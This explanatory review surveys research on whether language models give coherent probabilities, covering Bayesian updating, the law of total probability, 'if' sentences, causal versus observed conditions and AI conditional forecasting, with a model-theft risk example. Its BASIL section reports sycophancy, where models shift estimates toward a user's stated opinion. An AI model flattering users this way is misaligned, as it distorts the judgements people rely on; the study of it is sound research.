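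Their explanation is that a language model behaves like someone who imagines a few cases, counts those in which the event happens, and moves the result towards 50% because a few cases are weak evidence. Zhu had earlier developed this account of human judgement with Sanborn and Chater. With ten imagined cases and one simple setting for the size of the shift, an event with true probability p gets an average estimate of (10p + 1)/12. In the running example, theft followed by an attack (0.03) would get 0.108 and theft without an attack (0.07) would get 0.142. These add up to 0.25, but theft itself (0.1) would get 0.167. Theft, attack and huge damage together (0.0015) would get 0.085, which is more than 50 times too high. The three models are long out of date, but a pull towards 50% would most distort the small probabilities that risk analysts need.

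### Updating by Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., July 2025) measures how models revise their estimates. In one example, the researchers give the model "My favourite author is" and record the probabilities it assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words, before and after adding a sentence about preferring social observers. In separate runs, they record the probability it assigns to that sentence after text naming one author or the other. If the sentence is four times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, Bayes' rule requires that reading it multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four.

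The researchers compared the required and actual changes, both on a logarithmic scale, in 6,460 cases from ten categories. The correlation between the two, which they call the Bayesian coherence coefficient, was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across five model families, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of model size (correlation 0.906).

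The coefficient doesn't measure whether updates are the right size, so a model that always updated by exactly half as much as it should would still get a perfect 1. Every model updated too little. The slope of actual against required changes was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the smallest and largest models in each family. At 0.48, evidence that should quadruple the odds only about doubles them.

Imran and colleagues don't settle the cause of the shortfall, but it was greater when the evidence sentence was improbable text. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its content, and random error in the required changes flattens the fitted line even if the model's updates are sound. The models had also received only their initial training on text, without the later training that teaches a model to answer questions,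 so the results concern word probabilities and provide little evidence about the numbers a model would state.

### When the evidence is someone's opinion

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the probability of an outcome X, the probability of X given some evidence E, and the probability of E with and without X. In an invented example, a model answers 0.4 for X, 0.6 for E given X and 0.2 for E without X. Bayes' rule then gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or about 0.67, for X given E. If the model states 0.8 for X given E, that is 0.13 higher than its other answers imply.

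The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The typical gap (the root mean square) was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. These gaps are large, and asking instead how many times out of ten the model would call the outcome true raised the gap to 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and 0.50 for Haiku 4.5.

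The study is mainly about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A model's estimate may move towards a user's opinion because the model is sycophantic or because it reasonably treats the opinion as evidence. To separate the two, Atwell and colleagues asked each question in three forms: with no opinion, with an opinion attributed to a named third person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The table shows how far the estimates moved, in log-odds.

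| Model | Third person's opinion | Extra shift if it is the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |

If these shifts carried over to the running example, an analyst who said they expected an attack would move Haiku's estimate of P(M|D,T) from 0.30 to 0.33, and the small Llama model's to 0.58. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift would occur no matter who held the opinion. The comparison assumes that a rational listener would give the user's opinion the same weight as a stranger's, which is doubtful if the question is about the user's own workplace.

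Overall, adding the user's opinion barely changed the gap between the models' estimates and Bayes' rule, which rose by 0.004 for Haiku 4.5 and fell by 0.012 for GPT-4o mini. Atwell and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the opinion raised the estimate. Where Haiku's estimate was already too high, the gap grew by 0.032, and where it was too low, the gap shrank by 0.091. The growth is guaranteed, because raising an estimate that is already too high always moves it further from the target. The gap shrank in the other cases because Haiku had updated too little on the evidence, and its flattery of the user partly offset that error.

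Training can reduce the influence of a user's opinion, but it may increase the influence of a third person's. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on its own most Bayesian answers, the extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657.

### Beliefs about a hidden opponent

A model may update a probability correctly once but go wrong over a long series of updates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied models playing games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. In one game, the model plays many rounds against an opponent who is one of two types, and the prompt gives each type's habits. If the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second type 40%, the odds that the opponent is the first type should double each time the opponent plays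 A, in round 12 as much as in round 2.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They measured each model's estimates by asking the model and by fitting a linear probe to its internal activations. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. Both later followed it less closely. For the internal estimates, the Bayesian coherence coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 of this game and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first and too small later. An analyst who gives a model one incident report after another should therefore check whether the later reports still change its estimates.

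The internal estimates were also more accurate in four of five tests. In the fifth, which was about a secret word, the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method. The comparison favors the probe, which learned from thousands of games with known answers, so its greater accuracy may not mean that models hold better estimates than they state. Sobotka and colleagues addressed this by training the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. It came close to the probe when predicting how often the opponent played each action, but was near chance for the opponent's type when that required more inference. The model's own processing therefore seems to account for some of the probe's accuracy. For the opponent's type, though, the researchers took the "spoken" estimate from the probabilities of the possible answer words, not from a number the model wrote. The decline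 over many rounds may differ for stated probabilities.

### Averaging over an unknown fact

The most detailed test of current models is *Latent Coherence*, an October 2026 preprint by Peter Potash. It checks whether seven models' stated probabilities obey the law of total probability when the answer depends on a latent variable. LawZero wants its Predictor's probabilities to do the same.

One item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, and the model sees how many of each source's past reports were right. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, but nobody says which kind the *Vigoum Gazette* is. Let X be the closure and z the fact that the *Gazette* is careful. From the numbers in the prompt, the correct probability of z is 0.258. The *Gazette* reports that the plant will stay open, so a closure is less likely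 if it is careful (0.114) than if it is careless (0.374). The average is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

which is also the correct answer to the direct question about X.

A model gets each of these questions in a separate conversation. Each conditional question includes the supposition that a completely reliable check has shown the *Gazette* to be careful, or careless. The residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the average calculated from its other answers. If a model got all its other answers right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer, its residual would be 0.20. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

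A residual can arise because a model's answers vary slightly each time or because its judgments conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 for the same item suggest instability, which an analyst can reduce by averaging several answers. Residuals near 0.4 in all three wordings are persistent incoherence, which averaging won't remove.

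Averaging a residual over three wordings leaves some noise. If rewording typically changes a residual by 0.6, a perfectly coherent model's averages will still be about 0.6/√3 = 0.35 away from zero. To correct for this, the method squares each item's average residual, takes the mean of the squares, and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings. The persistent residual is the square root of the result.

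| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Same gap in percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
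| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent residual can exceed the mean residual because it gives extra weight to large gaps. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, but much of GLM's seems to come from instability, while Gemini's answers conflict in every wording. The interval excludes zero for four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), so they have at least some persistent incoherence, though GPT-6.1 Sol's is small.

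An analyst can't fix this with a standard correction. Haiku's direct answers were higher overall than its calculated averages, and Gemini's were lower, but these tendencies were small compared with the variation between items.

Reasoning for longer didn't help either. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. The wording that led to more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

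### Numbers, words and claims with several parts

The averages in the table hide large differences between kinds of question. Some questions give every probability as a number, while others use only words, such as "most sources are careful". One group is about claims that are true only if every part is true. Potash made these questions from a published set of factual claims and replaced all the names with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The figures below are mean residuals in log-odds.

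| Type of item | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis, numbers given | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Reports from sources, numbers given | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Claims with several parts, numbers given | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Fault diagnosis, words only | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Reports from sources, words only | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
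| Claims with several parts, words only | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

The first two rows only require calculation, and none of the seven models had a mean residual above 0.055 on them. Answers are less coherent when the evidence is verbal, but other factors also matter, since Haiku did better on fault diagnosis described only in words than on multi-part claims with all the numbers given.

A risk question is most like the last row of the table, because the evidence is mostly verbal and the harm requires several things to happen together. Near 50%, GPT-6.1 Sol's residual of 0.164 is equivalent to about 4 percentage points, and Haiku's 0.798 to about 19.

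### Whether large gaps mean large errors

Earlier studies of forecasting compared coherence and accuracy across models. *Latent Coherence* can also compare them across a single model's answers, because every item has a known correct answer. Within each model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1.

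Some of this is arithmetic, because if two answers to the same question are 0.5 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.5. The correlations also mix items that give every number with items that use only words. Averaged over the models, the error of the direct answer was 0.09 log-odds on the items with numbers and 0.69 on the items with only words, and the residuals were usually larger on the items with only words too. Residuals could therefore predict errors partly because both are larger on hard questions. An analyst already knows that a question about model theft is hard, and would want the residual to identify the worst answers among the hard questions.

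GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 only four, so the test has little power for the models an analyst would most want to use. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol's residual was at most 0.1, its direct answers also had an average error of 0.25, or about 6 percentage points near 50%. On the verbal items, part of any such error may come from a different reading of a word like "usually".

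### Two answers about batteries

Potash also tested interventional probabilities. In one item, technicians charged 300 batteries, and the model sees how many kept most of their capacity:

| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older production line | 110 of 139 | 3 of 23 |
| Newer production line | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |

Of the 196 batteries that the technicians charged slowly, 132 kept their capacity, a rate of 0.67. But the technicians mostly used slow charging on the older line, whose slowly charged batteries kept their capacity more often than the other line's. If someone charged every battery slowly, the rate would be the average of the two lines' rates, weighted by each line's share of all the batteries. The older line made 54% of them, so the rate would be 0.54 × 110/139 + 0.46 × 22/57 = 0.605.

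When asked what would happen if someone imposed slow charging, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.6735, the rate among batteries that were charged slowly without anyone imposing it. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 instead of the correct 0.275. The prompts supplied all the counts and named the production line as the only factor to adjust for, and both models had given every part of the correct calculation accurately in separate conversations. These were the only notable failures among 70 such answers, ten from each model.

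### How far the results reach

The comparison between models uses 95 items, and the estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57. Grok 4.7 ran on low reasoning effort, while DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 ran on high.

The most important limit for risk work is that Potash kept only items in which the correct probabilities of the event and of the latent variable were between 0.1 and 0.9. The small probabilities typical of such work are therefore untested. The scoring would also miss many contradictions between small probabilities, because it treats any answer below 0.01 as 0.01. In the running example, a direct answer of 0.0015 and a calculated total of 0.00247 would have a residual of zero.

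It is also unclear how to extend the results to smaller probabilities. If GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual stayed at 0.08 in log-odds, it would raise a probability of 0.00247 only to about 0.0027. If the gap instead stayed at 1.5 percentage points, 0.00247 could become 0.017, seven times as high.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Researchers can also look for coherence in a model's activations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, does this for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all from 2024. For each statement, its probes give the probabilities that the model treats it as true, as false, or as neither. "Neither" is for statements the model can't judge, such as a claim about where an invented city is.

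Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad took pairs of statements, A and B, about city locations, medical treatments or word definitions. They measured A, B, and the sentence "Given A, B". In the logic they use, the combined sentence is neither true nor false when A is false. In every other case it has the same status as B. Four inequalities follow:

- The probability that "Given A, B" is true can't exceed the probability that B is true.
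- The probability that it is false can't exceed the probability that B is false.
- The probability that it is neither must be at least the probability that A is false.
- The probability that it is neither can't exceed the probability that B is neither plus the probability that A is false.

The first of these would be wrong for ordinary conditional probabilities. In the running example, A is theft and B is an attack with the stolen weights. "Given theft, attack" is true in 3% of futures, false in 7%, and neither in the 90% without a theft. The 3% doesn't exceed the overall probability of such an attack, which is also 3%. The ordinary conditional probability counts only the futures with a theft, so it is 30%, ten times as high.

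At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four inequalities in any combination of model and subject. The standard is extremely strict, so this result is weaker evidence of incoherence than it appears. The three probabilities for "Given A, B" add up to 1, and their upper limits add up to 1 plus the probability that A is false, so the total room for error is the probability that A is false. For A, the study uses only statements that the model doesn't reject, so this room is often small. If it is zero, the probabilities for "Given A, B" must match those for B exactly. Suppose a probe gives B probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 for true, false and neither, and a separate probe gives "Given A, B" probabilities of 0.92, 0.03 and 0.05. The pair fails because 0.92 is above 0.90, although few people would call these estimates incoherent.

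The researchers also calculated how much the nine probabilities for each pair would have to change to satisfy the inequalities. The typical change was 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word definitions. By this measure, the probabilities look much more coherent, though a typical change of 0.062 across nine numbers can include one that changes by 0.15. Some of this approximate coherence may come from the probes themselves, because the researchers trained the probe for combined sentences on labels that follow the same logic as the inequalities.

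### Why the verdicts differ

The same model can do well on one score and badly on another. Starting from even odds, a model that always moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires, in log-odds, would reach only 0.75 on evidence that should take it to 0.90. Its Bayesian coherence coefficient would be a perfect 1, yet its error here would be 0.15 and none of its updates would be exactly right. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, using a score based on the size of errors. Imran and colleagues suspect that this kind of difference between scores explains the result. Unlike a correlation such as the Bayesian coherence coefficient, a score based on the size of errors can penalize a model for making more confident predictions.

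The size of the gaps also depends on which rule a study tests. The law of total probability takes an average, so changing one of the model's answers by a percentage point changes the result by at most a point. Bayes' rule takes a ratio, which can be far more sensitive. For example, if X has a probability of 0.5, and the evidence has a probability of 0.02 if X is true and 0.01 if it is false, then the probability of X given the evidence is 0.67. If the model rounds the 0.01 up to 0.02, the result falls to 0.50. Two of the three tasks in Atwell and colleagues' study used specific scenarios as evidence, and the probability of a specific scenario is hard to judge. This sensitivity may explain part of the large gaps they found, and its absence may partly explain the smaller gaps in *Latent Coherence*.

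Because the probability of a chain of risks is a product, a small change in percentage points can be a large relative change. In the running example, raising the last link from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the path probability from 0.0015 to 0.0018, which is only 0.03 percentage points but increases the estimated risk by a fifth. A model could therefore do well on a test of the law of total probability that measures errors in percentage points, and still give links whose product poorly matches its direct answer.

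The models also had different opportunities to calculate. Those in Potash's study could reason before answering, and many of their prompts contained every number they needed. A model asked directly whether the plant will close can work through both possibilities for the *Gazette*, which is the same calculation used to check that answer against its separate ones. Agreement then shows that the model can do the calculation reliably, but is weaker evidence that its unaided judgments are consistent. The other studies mostly used older or smaller models, and three took at least some estimates from word probabilities or activations, which gave the model no chance to write out its working. Questions about future events also don't supply the numbers for such a calculation, and Paleka and colleagues found frequent contradictions even in forecasts from one of the best reasoning models of 2024.

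## Does a stated conditional mean what the inference needs?

Coherence checks can miss it when a model answers the wrong question, because its answers can still be consistent with each other. The running example needs the probability of an attack in futures where a developer releases the model and someone steals it. A model might instead judge how reasonable the sentence "if the weights leak, an attack follows" sounds. Or it might estimate how often harm accompanies a condition when the analyst wants to know what the condition would cause.

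### "If A, then B" and "B, given A"

Suppose an analyst asks for the probability that "if someone steals the weights, the thief will mount a major attack". In elementary logic, this sentence means that either there is no theft or there is an attack, which has probability 0.9 + 0.03 = 0.93 in the running example. Someone who takes it as a prediction that both will happen would answer 0.03. The chain needs P(M|D,T), which is 0.3.

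Many philosophers think 0.3 is also the natural answer. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people judge an "if" sentence by supposing the first part is true and asking how likely the second part then is. In 1970 Robert Stalnaker proposed this as a general thesis: P(if A, then B) = P(B|A).

David Lewis proved in 1976 that the thesis fails if an "if" sentence is an ordinary claim, true or false in every possible future. Write C for "if A, then B". By the law of total probability,

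P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B) + P(C|not B) × P(not B).

If the thesis is general, it also holds for someone who has just learned B. For that person, the probability of C is P(B|A,B), which is 1. For someone who has learned that B is false, it is P(B|A, not B), which is 0. The right-hand side therefore shrinks to P(B). Since the left-hand side is P(B|A) by the thesis, P(B|A) = P(B), so A never makes any difference to B. In the running example, with B as an attack using the stolen weights, 0.3 would have to equal 0.03. (The proof assumes that A can happen both with and without B.)

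Philosophers still disagree about what to give up. Lewis kept the reading from elementary logic and said the conditional probability measures how appropriate the sentence is to assert. Adams denied that "if" sentences are true or false. Others treat the sentence as neither true nor false when there is no theft, like a void bet, so 0.3 is the probability that it is true *given* that it is either true or false. An analyst can avoid the dispute by asking for the probability of the outcome under a supposition, rather than the probability of an "if" sentence.

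### What models do with "if"

This difference in wording affects the numbers models give. Orth and colleagues took 144 conditionals from a psychology experiment with 12 everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The condition may support the outcome ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned"), count against it ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then her skin will continue to be pale"), or be irrelevant to it ("If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned"). Two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, rated each item five times on three scales: the probability of the outcome supposing the condition holds, the probability of the whole sentence, and the sentence's acceptability.

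If rating the sentence were the same as rating the conditional probability, the two numbers would rise together point for point, and relevance would add nothing. The largest Qwen model was far from this. When the condition was irrelevant, a 10-point rise in its conditional probability added only about 2 points to its rating of the sentence. At middling conditional probabilities, it rated sentences with a supporting condition about 30 points above those with an irrelevant one. The largest Llama model almost ignored relevance when it got a plain prompt, but three worked examples in the prompt were enough to make relevance matter, by about 19 points. (These figures combine the ratings of probability and acceptability.)

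This could make a useless safeguard look effective. If a warning label changes nothing, damage is as likely with it as without it. But the two parts of "if the developer adds a warning label, there will be damage" are unrelated, so a model that rates sentences as Qwen did would give it too low a number.

The experiment used the models' own ratings under the supposition as its standard of comparison, so it doesn't show whether those ratings were right. The ratings also correlated only weakly with the probabilities the models assigned to the words of the outcome (rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.33). An analyst who switched from stated ratings to word probabilities would get a very different set of links. All four models date from 2024.

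### What models do with "probably"

Much of the evidence for a risk estimate comes in words, and a model has to combine phrases such as "will probably try" and "might succeed" before it gives a number. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested this in 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 14,320 yes-or-no prompts that cover 13 patterns of inference. In one prompt, the model reads that Savir is probably going to be at a party and has to answer whether it is true that Savir might be there. The table gives average accuracy over all the models for seven of the patterns.

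| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably A; probably B | Probably both A and B | No | 43% |
| A might happen | Probably A | No | 45% |
| If A, then B | B is at least as likely as A | Yes | 54% |
| If A, then B; probably not B | Probably not A | Yes | 55% |
| Probably A | Probably A or B | Yes | 57% |
| If A, then B; probably A | Probably B | Yes | 70% |
| Probably A | A might happen | Yes | 74% |

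These averages include many small models and many awkward questions, which helps explain why they look so poor when guessing would score 50%. Half the questions were negated, and accuracy was 29% on those that began "Does it not follow that". Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Some of those errors are debatable, because someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir will come?" often expects a yes to mean that Savir *will* come. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the open models that allowed it. On questions without negation, Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones.

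The mistake in the table's first row, inferring that two events will probably both happen because each is probable, is the one most likely to affect a chain of risks. If each event has a probability of 0.6, the probability that both happen could be as low as 0.2. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference 96% of the time when the premises were about two people attending one event, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. A chain of risks can take the second form, for example when a thief steals a model and then uses it in an attack.

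The inference in the fourth row is sound when the "if" sentence is a fact, as the prompts state, but it can fail when that sentence is merely probable, as in the paper's formal version. Suppose A has probability 0.65, B has probability 0.6 given A, and B never happens without A. Then B has probability 0.39, so it probably won't happen, but A probably will. An analyst who supplies a premise such as "if thieves had the weights, we would see attacks" should therefore give its probability too.

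### Observing a condition and imposing it

An AI system can interpret a condition correctly and still give the wrong conditional probability for a decision. In the invented example below, developers mostly add a certain safeguard to their powerful models, because they worry about those. The counts cover 2,000 releases and show how many in each group led to harm.

| | With safeguard | Without safeguard |
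|---|---|---|
| Powerful models | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Weak models | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All models | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The safeguard halves the risk for both powerful and weak models, yet harm is more common among releases that have it. Both overall percentages are correct conditional probabilities. An insurer who knows only that a release has the safeguard should put the probability of harm at 0.082, because the safeguard is a sign of a powerful model. A regulator deciding whether to require the safeguard needs the interventional probability, P(harm|do(safeguard)), because requiring it for every model would not make weak models powerful.

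A model's power is a common cause here, because it affects both whether a developer adds the safeguard and whether harm follows. To adjust for it, as with the battery production lines earlier, we weight each row's rate of harm by that row's share of *all* releases:

P(harm|do(safeguard)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

P(harm|do(no safeguard)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

The ordinary conditional probability instead weights the same rates by each row's share of the releases *with* the safeguard: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.082. Two of the models asked about the batteries gave this kind of unadjusted figure.

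A decision to release a model is also an intervention. Suppose half of all finished models pass a safety test, and developers release only those. Suppose also that harm follows 0.1% of releases of models that passed, and would follow 5% of releases of models that failed. The observed probability of harm given release, P(H|D), is then 0.1%, but if developers released every model, it would be 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%. An executive who overrides a failed test and cites the industry's good record is using the 0.1% figure when the risk is 5%.

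Someone who knows the test result should use the rate for that result. More generally, if the description given to the AI system includes everything that influences both the decision and the harm, the decision reveals nothing more about those influences, so the observed and imposed probabilities are equal. They differ when the description leaves out one of these influences, as a short prompt usually does.

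The release is the only event the developer chooses, so it is the only one that needs to be treated as an intervention. The path probability for the decision is P(T|do(D)) × P(M|do(D),T) × P(H|do(D),T,M), with theft and attack as ordinary observed events. The second factor rightly reflects whatever a theft reveals, such as that a capable group thought the model worth stealing. But if the analyst wants to know what better security would achieve, the absence of theft must be treated as an intervention too. The record of models that nobody stole is then a poor guide, because many of them were not worth stealing.

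### Asking for the causal answer

Conditional prediction markets have a well-known problem with this distinction. In these markets, people trade contracts on an outcome, and the site refunds them if the condition is not met. In autumn 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten gave the example of whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a high price does not necessarily mean that a Democratic victory would harm the economy.

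Given the counts above, if traders know only whether a release will have the safeguard, a contract that pays $1 if harm occurs should cost about 8 cents with the safeguard and 6 cents without it. A company that took this difference for the safeguard's effect would drop it, even though it halves the risk. One remedy is to choose a few cases in advance, toss a coin in each to decide whether to use the safeguard, and refund all trades in the other cases. The coin toss is unrelated to how powerful the model is, so the prices should then move to 5.5 cents with the safeguard and 11 cents without it. This is a reasonable experiment for a minor safeguard, but not for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

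Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, whom the blog's author interviewed, were not enthusiastic about simply telling an AI forecaster to answer the causal question. They proposed building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, by adding variables such as whether the economy was good beforehand and whether the country is at war. This is adjustment with a model's estimates in place of counts. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to put to human forecasters but feasible with an AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company already tries something similar, and no study has measured how well it works.

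Adding more variables doesn't always help, however. Suppose the safeguard works by preventing jailbreaks. If the analyst compares only releases with the same number of jailbreaks, the safeguard will seem to do nothing, because the comparison holds fixed what the safeguard changes. The variables should describe the situation before the decision. They must also include the important common causes, and an AI system that suggests a list may miss one.

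### How good AI systems are at conditional forecasts

AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on questions from prediction sites and questions generated from data such as economic statistics. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). This means the data don't show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The superforecasters' predictions also date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

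Other assessments are a little less favorable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review based mainly on analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, puts AI systems ahead of the public but behind the best forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, still put the very best humans ahead of AI and expected parity in about six months. In the autumn account, the blog's view was that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

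The same account reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. The report is second-hand and gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large the gap was or whether the estimates were too high or too low. The interviewees expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than the average smart person. A new benchmarking experiment was due within months.

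They also described a failure that affects forecasts about AI. When someone tells an AI system to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast and then asks it for forecasts, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the view implies. Fast progress should raise some risks and lower others. For instance, it might make stolen weights obsolete within months, which would reduce the damage a thief could do later. An analyst who conditions on "superintelligence by 2030" could therefore get higher estimates for every link that look consistent with one another but don't describe any particular future.

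### Conditions that never come true

Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, whereas they can score an ordinary forecast once its date arrives. In the running example, 100 releases would produce about ten thefts for checking P(M|D,T) and only about three cases of theft and attack for checking P(H|D,T,M).

Asking for joint probabilities doesn't solve this. It lets every release be scored, since a theft followed by an attack either happens or doesn't, but releases without a theft contain no information about the link between theft and attack. Suppose a forecast gives theft a probability of 0.1 and an attack given theft a probability of 0.3. If both happen, its logarithmic score is ln 0.03, which is ln 0.1 (for the theft estimate) plus ln 0.3 (for the estimate of an attack given theft). If there is no theft, only the theft estimate is scored.

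The estimate can also determine whether its own condition comes true. Suppose the real risk of damage is 10% if a company releases a model and 0.1% if it doesn't, and the company releases only if the forecast risk is at most 4%. No single number is then right, because any forecast above 4% stops the release and makes the real risk 0.1%, while any lower forecast permits the release and makes it 10%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats this kind of problem as the "prophet's dilemma" and offers a conditional forecast as a way out. Here, that forecast would be 10% if the company releases and 0.1% if it doesn't. This works, for example, if the forecast affects damage only through the decision and no common cause affects both the decision and the damage. But the company will then never release the model, so nobody will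 find out whether the 10% was correct.

The forecasts that do get scored are a biased sample, too. Suppose half of a company's models have a true risk of 3% and half have a true risk of 5%, and the forecaster is equally likely to be two points too low or two points too high. The estimates are then 1% or 5% for the safer models and 3% or 7% for the others. With the 4% limit, the company releases only the models with estimates of 1% and 3%. Their average estimate is 2% and their average true risk is 4%, so the released models are twice as risky as forecast, even though the estimates for all the models are right on average.

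Simulated worlds avoid these problems because researchers can run them again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Forecasters get a fixed report on the state of a game and answer questions about its future. The researchers then continue the simulation and score the answers. They can also create pairs of worlds that differ by one intervention, and produce rare or disruptive outcomes to score forecasts against. For example, in 10,000 continuations of one game, an event with probability 0.03 would happen about 300 times.

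Researchers can also use the game to score forecasts about observed and imposed conditions separately. If players built walls mainly around cities that an enemy was about to attack, walled cities would fall more often than unwalled ones, even though adding walls to a saved game and continuing it would show that they protect the city. A forecaster who gives the same answer for cities observed to have walls and cities given walls has misunderstood at least one of the questions. Astral Codex Ten argues that forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting the game, but that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. That is plausible for errors of understanding but less so for errors of knowledge, because the rules of Freeciv are fixed and public, while there are no known rules for what thieves do with stolen weights.

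### Wording the question

An analyst can prevent some of these errors by stating the condition in its own sentence. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial forecasting tool, describes entering the condition and the question in separate fields and getting both branches back side by side. The difference between the branches is only observational, though, unless the condition is a choice and the wording makes that clear.

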